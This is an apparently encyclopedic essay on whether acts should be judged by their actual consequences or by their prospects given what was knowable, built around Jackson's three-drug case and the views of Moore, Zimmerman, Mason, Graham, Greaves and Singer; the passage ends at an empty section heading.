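# Judging choices by what was knowable or by what happened: prospective and actual-consequence standards

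## Two standards and a case that separates them

Moral philosophers disagree about what makes an act right when the person performing it cannot be sure of its results. Some hold that the right act is the one that would in fact turn out best, even if nobody could have known it. Others hold that it is the act with the best prospects, given the probabilities at the time of choice. The disagreement arose among consequentialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines their view as the claim that the moral rightness of an act depends only on consequences, which leaves open whether actual or expected consequences count. A hospital board reviewing a failed operation faces much the same question, as does an investor looking back on a lucky trade.

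Much of the recent debate centers on a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) reproduces it. Jill, a physician, can prescribe one of three drugs for her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Which drug should she prescribe?

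Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death 0. Suppose also that drug A is certain to produce a partial cure and that, on Jill's evidence, B and C are equally likely to be the complete cure.

| Act | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Prescribe B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Prescribe C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

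Drug A does not rank first in either of the middle columns, so Jill knows before she chooses that A is not the best drug for John. She also knows that A has by far the highest expected value, which is the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

This sets the case apart from ordinary bad luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. Alice's act had good prospects and a terrible result, but when she bought the ticket she could reasonably believe that doing so would also have the best outcome. Jill cannot believe that about giving John drug A, the safe drug, because she knows it is second best.

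The exact figures matter little. In the same case, Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, assigns 75 to the safe treatment, plus 100 or minus 100 to each risky one, and minus 50 to no treatment. Each risky treatment then has an expected value of 0, well below the safe one's 75. If anything, the numbers in the table favour the risky treatments, since a nearly healed rash is surely closer in value to a healed one than 90 is to 100 on a scale that extends down to death. Even with those numbers, Jill would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that B was the cure for B to be the better prospect.

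### The standards defined

According to the *actual-consequence standard*, which many philosophers call objective consequentialism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would in fact have turned out better, whatever anyone could have known. Suppose B is the cure. Then Jill acts rightly if she prescribes B and wrongly if she prescribes A, because B would have left John ten points better off. She also acts wrongly if she prescribes C. A defender of the standard can add that killing John is far worse than half-curing him, but both are wrong because a better alternative was available.

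According to the *prospective standard*, an act is right if and only if it was at least as good a prospect as any alternative, given the probabilities at the time of choice. A prospect here is the whole range of results that an act might have, together with the probability of each. To compare prospects, philosophers usually compute expected values. If an act *a* has possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on up to Oₙ, then

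EV(a) = V(O₁) × Pr(O₁ | a) + V(O₂) × Pr(O₂ | a) + … + V(Oₙ) × Pr(Oₙ | a)

where V(O₁) is the value of the first outcome and Pr(O₁ | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*. For drug B the sum is 100 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5, or 50. The name misleads slightly, as Feldman warns, because expected value is not an amount that anybody expects. Nobody who prescribes B expects a result worth 50. John will be cured or he will be dead.

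By the prospective standard, Jill acts rightly if she prescribes A and wrongly if she prescribes B or C. Nothing she learns afterwards changes this, so prescribing A was still right even if a laboratory later identifies B as the cure.

The act with the best prospect can differ from the act that is most likely to be best. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman first states the Prospective View as the claim that an agent ought to do what is "probably the best option", but he warns that this formulation is extremely rough. The drug case shows why, since B and C each have a one-in-two chance of being the best drug and A has no chance. Someone who always chose the act most likely to be best would gamble with John's life. To arrive at A, Jill has to weigh how good or bad each result would be as well as how probable it is.

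Expected value is one way of doing that, but Mason leaves room for others, such as maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible result is least bad. She thinks maximin may suit cases where the risks fall mainly on one person or group. It also favours A, whose worst result is 90, compared with 0 for B and C. Defenders of the prospective standard disagree about whether the probabilities that count are those Jill in fact assigns or those her evidence supports.

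The two standards can differ only when the agent is uncertain what each act would bring about. If she knew for certain, each act would have one possible outcome, so its expected value would equal its actual value and the same act would be right by both standards. Even under uncertainty, the standards agree whenever the act with the best prospects turns out best, as it would have if Alice's bus had arrived safely.

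### Outcome, act, agent and policy

A person who says "that was a bad decision" could mean any of several things. Zimmerman imagines a careless Jill who covers the three drugs with a cloth, reaches underneath and gives John whichever one she pulls out. Suppose she pulls out B, and B is the cure.

Everyone can agree that the outcome could not be better. The two standards give different verdicts on Jill's act. Giving John drug B was right by the actual-consequence standard but wrong by the prospective standard, because choosing blindly among the three drugs has an expected value of about 63, and she could have had 90 by reading the labels. Jill herself was reckless with a patient's life, and one can say so without first settling whether her act was right. One can also judge the policy she followed over many cases. A clinic that treated all such patients by reaching under a cloth would kill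 about one in three of them.

We can judge an agent well and the act badly, or the reverse, as two cases in Smith's *Subjective Rightness* show. In the first, an aeroplane has hit a skyscraper, and Tom, a security guard, believes that the lifts are about to fail. He means well and makes a sensible choice given that belief, sending the office workers down the stairs. The stairs take too long and they all die, although the lifts would have carried them to safety. In the second case, a guard named Joan has the same belief about the lifts, and a grudge against her former husband, who works in the building. She tries to get his firm's employees killed by directing them into the lifts. The lifts keep working and everyone survives, whereas the stairs would have killed them. Smith observes that we feel pulled to call each of these acts both right and wrong.

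Mason separates two questions about the agent, whether they chose rationally and whether they acted in good conscience. She gives the example of an officer, brainwashed by years in the army, who orders a court martial because he sincerely believes it is his duty. She also notices that people's purpose in looking back affects the words they choose. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may naturally say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B, because she is thinking about the next patient. John, thinking about whether he has a sensible doctor, may just as naturally say that she did the right thing in giving him A.

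Some consequentialists judge acts by policies, and the same dispute arises for them. A rule-consequentialist holds that an act is right if it conforms to a rule that would do the most good if people generally followed it. As Zimmerman's treatment of the theory makes clear, this could mean either the rule that would actually do the most good or the one that would probably do so. The two can differ because a population, like a patient taking a drug, can be unlucky with a rule, even though luck tends to even out across the many cases the rule covers.

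### From Sidgwick to the present split

The terms "subjective" and "objective" rightness go back to Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who used them in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), though not quite as philosophers do now. On Smith's account, Sidgwick called an act subjectively right when the agent believed it to be right, and objectively right when it was the agent's duty in the actual circumstances. Neither term describes the prospective standard. In Jill's case, drug A has the best prospects even though it is not the best drug and she does not believe it is.

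G. E. Moore gave the actual-consequence standard its classic defence in *Ethics* (1912). He thought the most serious objection to it was the case of a man who takes every care to find the best course and follows it, but an accident he could not have foreseen makes it turn out worse than another. Moore held that this man acted wrongly, outrageous as that may seem, but that he is not to blame and may even deserve praise.

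Moore could say both things because of his account of blame. He argued that whether someone deserves blame depends on whether blaming them, which is a separate act, would be right. Blaming a careful man for an accident would serve no good purpose and would probably do harm. Moore also accepted what he called a paradox, that a person may deserve the strongest condemnation for choosing an act that is in fact right. In the drug case, then, Jill acts wrongly if she gives John the safe drug, though she may deserve praise for it. If she gambles on B and cures him, she acts rightly but may deserve severe blame.

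Others distinguished several senses of "right". The best act in the actual circumstances is right in one sense, and the most fitting act in light of the agent's beliefs is right in another. This solution emerged from work on such cases in the first half of the twentieth century, and Smith names Bertrand Russell, C. D. Broad, H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross among the prominent writers. According to Zimmerman, Ross tacitly assumed in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people ought to do what is actually best, but rejected that view in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939) in favour of what the agent believes to be best. Ross credited Prichard's article "Duty and Ignorance of Fact" with changing his mind.

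Zimmerman doubts that it helps to distinguish several senses of "ought". He argues that a conscientious doctor who asks what she ought to do wants to know which one drug to give, and that it is no use telling her that she objectively ought to give one and prospectively ought to give another. Feldman also treats the standards as rivals, pointing out that they cannot both be true because they count different acts as right.

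Later consequentialists remain divided. Mason lists Feldman, Julia Driver and Peter Graham with Moore as judging acts by their actual results, and J. J. C. Smart, Jackson and Zimmerman among those who judge acts by their prospects. Jackson held that an agent ought to maximise expected moral utility, meaning expected value with outcomes ranked as morality ranks them. *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) quotes Jackson's remark that in acting "we must perforce use what is available to us at the time". Some philosophers keep actual results as the test of rightness and recommend expected value only as a method for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers apply the label "objective consequentialism" to theories that look to objectively probable results as well as to those that look to actual results.

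### Why the question reaches beyond consequentialism

Few moral theorists think that results count for nothing. Someone who believes in a duty to rescue people, or to repair the harm one has done, has to care about what an act will bring about, and will often have to guess. Smith describes a third security guard, Pete, whose moral code requires him to save the lives of the people in the building. Pete estimates that they have a 20 per cent chance of surviving if they take the lifts, which may fail on the way down, and a 50 per cent chance if they take the stairs, so he sends them to the stairs. They die, but the lifts would have saved them. Whether Pete did his duty depends on whether the duty is to save people or to give them the best chance, and non-consequentialists can be unsure which it is too.

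The same thing happens with duties that seem unrelated to results. A juror may believe that it is always wrong to convict an innocent person and still have to vote on a defendant who is only probably guilty. If the juror voted to convict because all the evidence pointed to guilt, but the defendant was innocent, one can say that the juror did wrong without knowing it, or that the juror did nothing wrong. Smith makes the same point about lying, theft and adultery, since a person can be mistaken about whether a statement is true, who owns a bicycle, or whether a lover is married. Zimmerman extends the point to any theory that ranks acts, whether by respect for rights, the display of virtue or compliance with a contract. One can still ask whether people ought to do what is actually best on that ranking or what is probably best.

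Consequentialists have the advantage here of a quantity to average. Jill can weigh John's possible death against his possible cure because both have a value on the same scale. A theory consisting only of absolute prohibitions has no such scale, and Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that absolutists cannot give a workable account of what to do under uncertainty. Mason therefore limits her argument for the prospective standard to theories that base rightness on goodness. She thinks that under a pure deontology (a theory of duties that makes no use of goodness), an agent who does not know which act is right has no basis for a compromise.

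## Judging by what was knowable: whose information and which probabilities

Anyone who accepts the prospective standard has to choose whose probabilities go into the calculation. The choice usually matters, but it makes no difference in the drug case, because Jill's opinions about the three drugs fit everything she has read and nobody can tell her more.

Suppose a mountain guide has to bring his party down before a storm by one of four routes. He thinks the wind will blow from the south, so he believes the north ridge is safest. But he has misread the forecast in his pocket, which predicts a north wind and so favours the south path. If he had phoned the warden's hut, he would have learned that the bridge on the south path is down, and the valley track would then have looked safest. But a weak layer of snow that nobody could have detected lies above the valley track, and it has a one in five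 chance of giving way that afternoon. The chance of an avalanche in the east gully is one in a hundred.

| Source of the probabilities | Best prospect |
|---|---|
| The guide's own beliefs | North ridge |
| The evidence he had | South path |
| The evidence he could have gathered | Valley track |
| The objective chances | East gully |

A belief-relative version of the standard implies that the guide ought to take the ridge. An evidence-relative version implies that he ought to take the south path or the valley track, depending on whether his evidence includes what he could easily have found out. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham calls the defenders of these versions Belief Subjectivists and Evidence Subjectivists, though he sides with Moore.

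On a chance-relative version, the guide ought to take the gully. An objective chance is a probability that belongs to the world rather than to anybody's state of information, such as an atom's even chance of decaying within the hour. Even though the gully had the better chances, the valley track may turn out to be the best way down if the snow above it happens to hold. Objective chances can't be used to defend Jill's choice of drug A. The chemistry of drugs B and C is already settled, so if B is the cure, its chance of curing John is close to 1 whatever Jill thinks. In that case she ought to prescribe B on a chance-relative standard, as Moore holds. Anyone who thinks she ought to prescribe A needs probabilities that reflect her ignorance, and those have to come from her beliefs or her evidence.

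### Uncertainty about values

An agent can also be wrong or unsure about what matters. Mason lists three inputs to a prospect: beliefs about the situation, probabilities and values. Each can be what the agent actually thinks or what she ought to think. Jackson used the agent's actual beliefs but the correct values. Mason objects that actual beliefs can be crazy. She does not want to demand perfect rationality either, partly because perfectly rational people would never end up in many of the situations that real people face. Her own version, "moderate objective prospectivism", uses the beliefs, probabilities and values of a reasonable person, meaning someone good enough at estimating and at seeing what is at stake. She accepts that this is somewhat vague.

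Zimmerman makes values depend on evidence as well. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, illustrates why he might. Jill can relieve a patient's condition with a harmless drug or cure it with either of two others. Preparing one of these requires killing a dog, and preparing the other requires destroying the last of an unremarkable species of lichen. A guru tells her that one of these acts would sacrifice something of immense importance and the other would not, but he will not say which. Jill knows what each drug does and is ignorant only about value, but playing safe seems as sensible here as in the original case.

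To handle such cases Zimmerman averages twice. The projected value of an outcome O is the average of the values it might have, weighted by their probabilities on the agent's evidence:

PV(O) = V₁ × Pr(O has value V₁) + V₂ × Pr(O has value V₂) + …

The projected value of an act is then the average of the projected values of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the act makes each one. Suppose relief is worth 40, a cure is worth 50, and losing something of immense importance is worth −1,000. If Jill's evidence about the lichen's importance is evenly balanced, a cure that means losing the lichen has a projected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (50 − 1,000), or −450. That is less than 40, so she should settle for relief.

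But some people have terrible evidence about value, or use it terribly. Littlejohn, in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*, imagines a father choosing between two vaccines that protect his daughter equally well against cervical cancer. One also protects against a sexually transmitted infection, and he counts this against it because he wants the fear of disease to keep her from having sex before marriage. Littlejohn is sure that the father fails to do what he should, but is not sure that Zimmerman can agree. Mason can, since no reasonable person would share the father's values. But then the father may be unable to see what he ought to do, which is also the complaint people make about the actual-consequence standard.

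### The argument from the conscientious doctor

Ordinary ignorance does not refute the actual-consequence standard. Take a doctor who could give penicillin to a patient with an annoying but harmless condition. It would cure him, but for all she knows it would poison him, so she withholds it. By the actual-consequence standard she acts wrongly. But she does not know this, and can honestly say that she has no idea which choice is the right one. Jill cannot say the same about drug A, and Zimmerman builds his argument on the difference:

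1. A morally conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, all things considered.
2. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would prescribe drug A, knowing that it is not the best drug for John.
3. If the actual-consequence standard were true and Jill knew it, she would know that prescribing A was wrong.
4. So a conscientious doctor who knew the standard to be true would deliberately do what she believed to be wrong. That contradicts (1), so the standard is false.

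Jackson reached the same conclusion by a different argument. He held that a moral theory must guide action, and that whatever guides an agent must be present to her mind. The fact that B is the cure is not present to Jill's. Mason rejects both arguments. An unreasonable doctor may be as unable to work out a reasonable person's probabilities as Jill is to identify the cure, so an evidence-relative standard can also fail to guide people. The conscientious person hopes in one sense to do what is best and in another to do what is rational, and Mason does not see how these hopes could decide between the standards.

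Mason argues instead from what consequentialists care about. Suppose a tennis player can choose a safe strategy that will win her many points but lose the match, or one of two risky strategies. She knows that one of the risky strategies will win easily and the other will lose badly, but not which is which. She ought to gamble, because in tennis only winning counts. Mason calls the corresponding moral view "bestness fetishism", and it implies that Jill should gamble too. But consequentialists care about how much good there is, so for them the small gain from a complete cure does not justify risking John's death. Likewise, a company that cared only about profit would design its investment software to pick the best prospects rather than chase the largest conceivable gain.

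This explains very well why Jill should choose A. To show that A is *right*, it also needs the premise, which Mason accepts, that rightness is an instruction to an agent and should suit her position. Someone who thinks an act's rightness is a fact about it, whatever the agent knows, can agree with everything Mason says about tennis and investment and still hold that Jill's choice was sensible but wrong.

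### Graham's reply

In a 2010 article, Graham attacked the first step of Zimmerman's argument. Suppose prescribing A is slightly wrong, while prescribing the lethal drug would be gravely wrong. A conscientious person cares about how wrong an act is, not only whether it is wrong, so she may knowingly accept a minor wrong to avoid risking a much worse one. *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* also defends the view that conscientious concern comes in degrees. Non-consequentialists can give this reply too. In an example of Mason's, an agent can either lie or choose between two other acts, one of which will cause someone's death while the other will do only good. If she cannot tell which is which, she should surely lie.

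Jill cannot identify any option that is not wrong. A conscientious person usually can, and then has no reason to do wrong knowingly, which is why the first step looked obvious. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that Jill's inability keeps Zimmerman's argument from being decisive, but finds it odd to imagine her thinking "I know this is wrong" as she hands over the safe drug.

How well the reply works depends on how one measures wrongness. Jill has to weigh how wrong each act might be. If she only minimised her chance of doing wrong, she would rule out drug A, which is certain to be wrong. For a consequentialist, the natural measure of wrongness is how far an act falls short of the best one available. Drug A is certain to fall short by 10, while drugs B and C would each fall short by either 0 or 100, an average of 50. On this measure she should choose A, as Graham wants.

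But she will then always do what the prospective standard requires. An act's expected shortfall is the expected value of whichever option turns out best, minus the expected value of the act. The expected value of whichever option turns out best is the same for every act she is comparing, at least where her choice does not affect which drug is the cure. So the act with the smallest expected shortfall is also the act with the greatest expected value. The only remaining disagreement is about whether to call that act wrong.

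Graham could break the tie by giving wrongdoing some weight beyond the good that it forgoes. If he adds a fixed penalty *k* for doing wrong, drug A scores 10 + *k* and drug B scores half of (100 + *k*). Once *k* is greater than 80, drug B has the lower score, so Jill should risk John's life for an even chance of doing no wrong, which hardly anyone would call conscientious.

Mason reaches much the same verdict without the numbers. She thinks Graham's view is either prospectivism in clumsier words or unworkable. If wrongness comes in quantities that one can weigh against risks, it plays the same role as badness. If wrong acts can only be ranked, nobody can say how much risk of a worse wrong is worth running to avoid a lesser one.

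So Graham does stop the drug case from refuting the actual-consequence standard. A conscientious person can coherently do a small wrong knowingly to avoid risking a large one. But he gives up the idea that knowing an act is wrong settles whether to do it, since Jill can be certain that giving drug A is wrong and it still makes sense for her to give it.

Littlejohn suggests another reply for the objectivist. A teacher thinks a student should go to law school but knows she will apply only to graduate programs in philosophy, so he advises her to pick a highly ranked department. He still thinks law school would be best, but he is telling her what she ought to do *given that* she will not go. Perhaps Jill ought to prescribe A only in this conditional sense, given that she cannot tell the cure from the poison. Littlejohn admits that the objectivist would still have to explain how such conditional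 obligations work.

### The problem of advice

One of Graham's own arguments for objectivism uses a case about advice. In it, you have promised Kenneth that you will switch on a light at six o'clock, and all your evidence indicates that it is not yet six. A friend who knows that it is six tells you that you are obliged to switch on the light. Her statement seems true, although nothing in your beliefs or evidence supports it.

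Mason replies that "you ought to" can be shorthand for "the evidence from where I stand favours it". If a knowledgeable colleague told Jill to prescribe B, she would ask how he knew, rather than answer that this was false given her evidence. Littlejohn objects that the colleague seems to be disagreeing with Jill about what she should do, and two people who merely report different bodies of evidence do not disagree.

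The problem gets worse if the adviser's words change what is right. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a case in which your evidence favours C over D and you consult a guru who knows C would be disastrous. Whichever option he recommends, you then have good reason to expect it to be better, so on the prospective view his advice is true, even if he perversely recommends C. A prospectivist can say that the guru did something dreadful in recommending C, but must also accept, implausibly, that he told you nothing false.

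More recently, Graham has appealed to the conscientious person in arguing against his opponents. In *Subjectivism and the morally conscientious person's concern to avoid acting wrongly* (2024), he argues that because her main concern is to avoid acting wrongly, an act's wrongness cannot depend solely on facts about the agent's mind.

### From evidence back to belief

The argument from the conscientious doctor also threatens the evidence-relative standard. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, describes a doctor, Harry, who must choose quickly among three treatments, E, F and G. Each might cure his patient, but the patient might lose a foot with E, his left hand with F, or his right hand with G, each loss being worse than the one before. Harry's evidence determines the probability of each result, but he has not had time to work these probabilities out. A reliable colleague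 tells him only that E is not the best prospect on that evidence. If Harry is conscientious, he would still choose E, knowing that it is not the best prospect, just as Jill chooses A knowing that it is not the best drug.

Zimmerman accepted the point and changed his view. He now distinguishes the evidence a person has from the evidence she has availed herself of, and uses only the degrees of belief that she both holds and is justified in holding. Mason, by contrast, thinks that Harry's case is no more of a problem for her view than Jill's case is for objectivism, and that both cases show we need a further, more subjective "ought" for people who cannot work out what is right.

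A case of Littlejohn's shows how far a person's confidence can differ from what her evidence supports. A doctor has a drug that will make her patient much better (+40). Her former statistics professor brings two more, one that cures quickly (+80) and one that kills slowly (−200). He will tell her which is the cure if she answers a question correctly. If she gets it wrong, he will flip a mental coin to decide whether to tell her the truth. A firm gets 40 per cent of its widgets from Alphatown, where 3 per cent are defective, and 60 per cent from Betaville, where 6 per cent are defective. How probable is it that a defective widget came from Betaville? She answers 75 per cent, and he names a drug.

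Littlejohn leaves the sum to the reader. Out of every 1,000 widgets, 36 are defective ones from Betaville and 12 are defective ones from Alphatown, so 75 per cent of the defective widgets come from Betaville. Her answer was correct, so her evidence makes it certain that the drug the professor named is the cure. But suppose she is bad at sums. If *p* is her confidence in her answer, the named drug is the cure with probability (1 + *p*)/2, and its expected value is 140*p* − 60. That beats the reliable drug only if she is more than about 71 per cent sure of her arithmetic, so it would be reckless to trust the professor if she is less sure than that.

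Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, argues that if prospectivists reject the facts as the standard because it is wrong to take unreasonable risks, they should, for the same reason, base obligation on belief rather than evidence. He accepts that people would then act wrongly only when they deserved blame, which he thinks would make wrongdoing rare, and that someone with no beliefs about what is best would have no obligations. He also accepts that Hitler's order to commit genocide would have been permissible if Hitler believed it was best. Spelman tries to soften this by keeping a separate notion of what is *morally best*, which does not depend on belief, so that we can still say such a person fell terribly short of it.

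Most philosophers will think that a theory with this implication about Hitler is mistaken. The belief-relative standard also gives less guidance than it seems to. Mason describes someone who asks what to do because she does not know whether keeping a promise matters more than producing good results. On Ross's version of the view, she ought to do what she thinks is right, but she has no opinion about which act that is.

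### Culpable ignorance

If only the evidence that a person has counts, then careless people seem to be judged too leniently. If the guide had read his forecast properly and taken the south path, he would have acted rightly, even though a phone call could have told him about the bridge. Zimmerman's revised view makes the problem worse. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that if you borrow a book, promise to return it and then forget all about it, you may no longer have an obligation to return it, because you no longer have any beliefs about it. The same review describes jurors whose unconscious racial bias makes them misjudge the evidence and convict a defendant who has proved his innocence. Surely they violate his right to an acquittal, but on Zimmerman's view we cannot say so until we have worked out which vote had the best prospects given the jurors' beliefs, leaving out the irrational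 ones.

Perhaps we should count the evidence that a person could have gathered, but it is hard to say how much that includes, and Zimmerman admits he has little to say about what makes evidence "available". A deeper problem is that counting this evidence can require the gamble that the prospective standard was meant to rule out. Suppose a laboratory could have told Jill that B is the cure, but she has not sent off the sample. If what she ought to do depends on the evidence she could have gathered, she ought to prescribe B now, without the test.

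It seems better to judge the investigation as a separate act, by its own prospects. With the test Jill can be sure of a complete cure, which is worth 10 more than drug A. So she ought to order it if the delay, expense and discomfort together count for less than 10, and to prescribe A straight away if they count for more. If B and C were her only options, the test would be worth up to 50. By this reasoning the guide acted wrongly by not phoning the hut, since a call takes a minute and people's lives were at risk. His later choice of path might still have been right, given what he knew by then.

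This also lets prospectivists partly explain why conscientious people investigate. They can say that investigating improves the prospects for everyone affected, which is true. But a worried doctor who looks something up also seems to want to find out what she ought to do. Prospectivists cannot easily explain her investigation that way, because if obligations depend on evidence, new evidence changes what she ought to do rather than revealing what she ought to have been doing all along.

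The two-stage view also does not help with the forgetful borrower, who may have done nothing he knew was careless. Zimmerman would not blame him. He argues that someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for the ignorance, which requires that it result from something he did while believing it was wrong. He thinks ignorance rarely has such a history, so people deserve blame much less often than we suppose. He does not try to prove that such histories are rare, and one can also dispute the principle. Aquinas held that ignorance does not excuse a man who would have done the same thing had he known better.

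Zimmerman holds that we have a right not to have risks imposed on us, but no right against harm as such. Littlejohn points out that, on this view, people who injure others apparently owe their victims no compensation unless what they did was risky from their own point of view. Someone injured by a driver might reasonably ask why the driver's information should matter more than hers.

### Missing probabilities and cluelessness

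Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and often nobody has them. Zimmerman's considered view is that one ought to choose one's "best bet", which will often be the act with the greatest expected value but may involve some other principle where probabilities are missing. He also allows for exceptions where the probabilities exist. One possible result may be so momentous that it outweighs everything else, however improbable. Or two results may be equally probable, but the evidence for one probability may be much thinner, as with a coin tossed a thousand times and a coin nobody has examined. In *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (2006), Zimmerman grants that there may be no very helpful answer to the question of what to do when one does not know what one ought to do.

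James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) raised the more general worry that we have almost no idea what the total consequences of our acts will be. In Lenman's example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a remote ancestor of Hitler. Much smaller acts may have effects on that scale. If you stop to help a stranger with her shopping, she gets home a few minutes later and may conceive a different child than she otherwise would have. That child will have different descendants, who will do different things for as long as there are people. These effects are likely to matter far more than the shopping, and nobody can say whether they will be good or bad.

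So if the actual-consequence standard is true, we have almost no idea whether any ordinary act is right. Dale Dorsey replied in 2012 that this should worry consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge worries people who believe in an external world. There can be a fact about which act is right even if we never learn it.

The prospective standard gives a better answer in cases like the stranger's shopping. For every story in which helping her leads to a great benefit centuries later, there is an equally probable one in which *not* helping her leads to the same benefit. Suppose that helping her does a foreseeable good worth 1 and that, compared with not helping, the unforeseeable effects will be worth either +1,000,000 or −1,000,000, with equal probability. The unforeseeable effects add 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 0 to the difference in expected value, so the expected value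 of helping is higher by 1. By this standard you should help her, even though the probability that helping will turn out better is exactly one half.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts this reasoning for what she calls simple cluelessness. The reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, the principle that we should treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no more reason to expect one than another. Such principles have a bad reputation because dividing up the possibilities differently can often give different probabilities. Here, however, each possible benefit of helping has an exact counterpart among the possible benefits of not helping, and it is hard to see what could justify favouring one side.

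The cancellation fails when we have specific reasons to expect an act to have certain indirect effects, and the reasons conflict. For example, a programme that saves children's lives in a poor country may increase the population, or it may reduce it in the long run if parents who expect their children to survive decide to have fewer. A larger population may strain the water supply or provide more people to improve it. Someone who studies these questions will find evidence on several sides, but the evidence for each effect is different, so she has no reason to think that the effects balance exactly.

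Suppose that the foreseeable benefit of the programme is 10, and that its indirect effects will be worth either +100, with probability *p*, or −100. Its expected value is then 200*p* − 90, which is positive only if *p* is greater than 0.45. If we know from the evidence only that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.6, the expected value is between −30 and +30, and we cannot say whether the programme is better than doing nothing. Making the programme slightly better would not help. If the foreseeable benefit rose from 10 to 15, the range would be −25 to +35.

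Greaves thinks that cases of this kind are much harder for consequentialists, and she examines models in which an agent has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. An act may then look better than the alternative on some of the probabilities and worse on others. One possible rule permits either choice, and another selects the act whose worst expected value is least bad, but the definition of expected value does not favour either rule. The belief-relative standard would often avoid the problem, though it can give two people different obligations even when their shared evidence favours neither one's probability. A donor who is 50 per cent confident that the indirect effects are good gets an expected value of +10 and ought to fund the programme. Her neighbour, who has read the same studies but is 40 per cent confident, gets −10 and ought to keep his money.

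## Whether a standard nobody can apply in advance is still a standard

Defenders of the actual-consequence standard can ignore the dispute between the donor and her neighbour. On their view, whether funding the programme is right depends on its actual consequences, however the two of them read the evidence. But neither can know those consequences before writing a cheque, and they may never learn them afterwards. If people cannot apply a standard when they have to choose, they can reasonably doubt that it is a standard at all.

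### Singer's charge of incoherence

Marcus Singer, an American moral philosopher, argued that it is not. In *Actual consequence utilitarianism* (1977) he attacked the standard as Moore had held it and called it incoherent, which is a stronger complaint than calling it hard to use. Temkin (1984), in *Singer, Moore, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, reports that Singer made a claim about Moore, who he thought had intended to provide a criterion of right and wrong, and a claim about moral theories in general, which he thought must provide one. One can set out the argument like this:

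1. Any moral theory must provide a criterion of right and wrong, and Moore intended his theory to do so.
2. A criterion is something that people can use to verify whether a particular act is right.
3. According to Moore's theory, an act is right if and only if no alternative would have had better total consequences.
4. Nobody can verify that an act meets this condition.
5. So Moore's theory does not provide a criterion. It fails to do what any moral theory must do, and what Moore intended it to do.

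Step 4 is easy to support. Before an act, its results have not happened yet. Afterwards, they continue indefinitely, and the alternatives nobody chose have no results to inspect.

"Incoherent" is an odd word for a standard that nobody can apply in advance. It is consistent to suppose that one of Jill's three drugs is best for John and that she will never find out which. Singer's charge makes sense only as a complaint that the standard is useless, as a ruler with no markings is useless for measuring, so it depends on what a standard is for.

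Temkin first replied in a three-page note, *Actual Consequence Utilitarianism* (1978). Loren Lomasky addressed the charge the same year in *Is Actual Consequence Utilitarianism Incoherent?*, and Singer returned to the subject in *Incoherence, inconsistency, and moral theory* (1982). In his 1984 paper Temkin rejects both of Singer's claims.

Temkin argues that when Moore used the words "criterion" and "test", he did not mean anything that people could verify. Moore's own text supports this. He called the fifth chapter of *Ethics* "Results the Test of Right and Wrong", yet he grants in that chapter that people hardly ever know for certain which of their options will have the best consequences. If he had meant a test that people could carry out, this would have contradicted his title. He seems to have meant something more like what makes a banknote genuine. A note is genuine if and only if the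 central bank issued it. Cashiers cannot see who issued a note, so they look for a watermark, but a forgery that passed every possible check would still be a forgery.

Temkin objects that Singer assumes that every moral theory must provide a usable test, when he needs to prove it. Moore was a realist, who thought that a moral judgement could be true whether or not anyone could verify it. Most of us think this way about other subjects. The number of herring in the North Sea at noon on 1 May 1850 was either odd or even, though nobody will ever know which. Temkin argues that Singer must either reject realism in general, and deny that there is any fact about the herring, or stop thinking that moral judgements are objectively true or false.

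Singer could reply that it doesn't matter if nobody can find out a fact about herring, but the fact that someone ought to do something should affect what she does. He could then accept that there are undiscoverable facts about fish and still deny that there are obligations nobody could recognise. But he would now be asking for guidance instead of verification, and verifying years later that an act had been right would not provide guidance. This is Jackson's argument, so Singer would have to answer Mason's objection to it.

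*Option Ranges*, an article about which acts count as open to an agent, raises an objection close to Singer's. It argues that any choice offers indefinitely many possible acts, so nobody can survey them all, and nobody has ever known that an act was the best available. The article concludes that the standard gives people neither a method for choosing nor a criterion for judging.

This argument works better for right acts than for wrong ones. We can show that an act was wrong by finding one better alternative, whereas showing that it was right requires ruling out every alternative. Once a laboratory identifies B as the cure, Jill can tell that A was not the best drug for John without considering any drug besides these two, at least if we set aside distant effects that might reverse the comparison.

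Singer complains that people cannot tell which acts meet the actual-consequence standard. Jill's case is stranger, because she knew before she chose that A was wrong by that standard, and it still made sense for her to give it.

### Criterion and decision procedure

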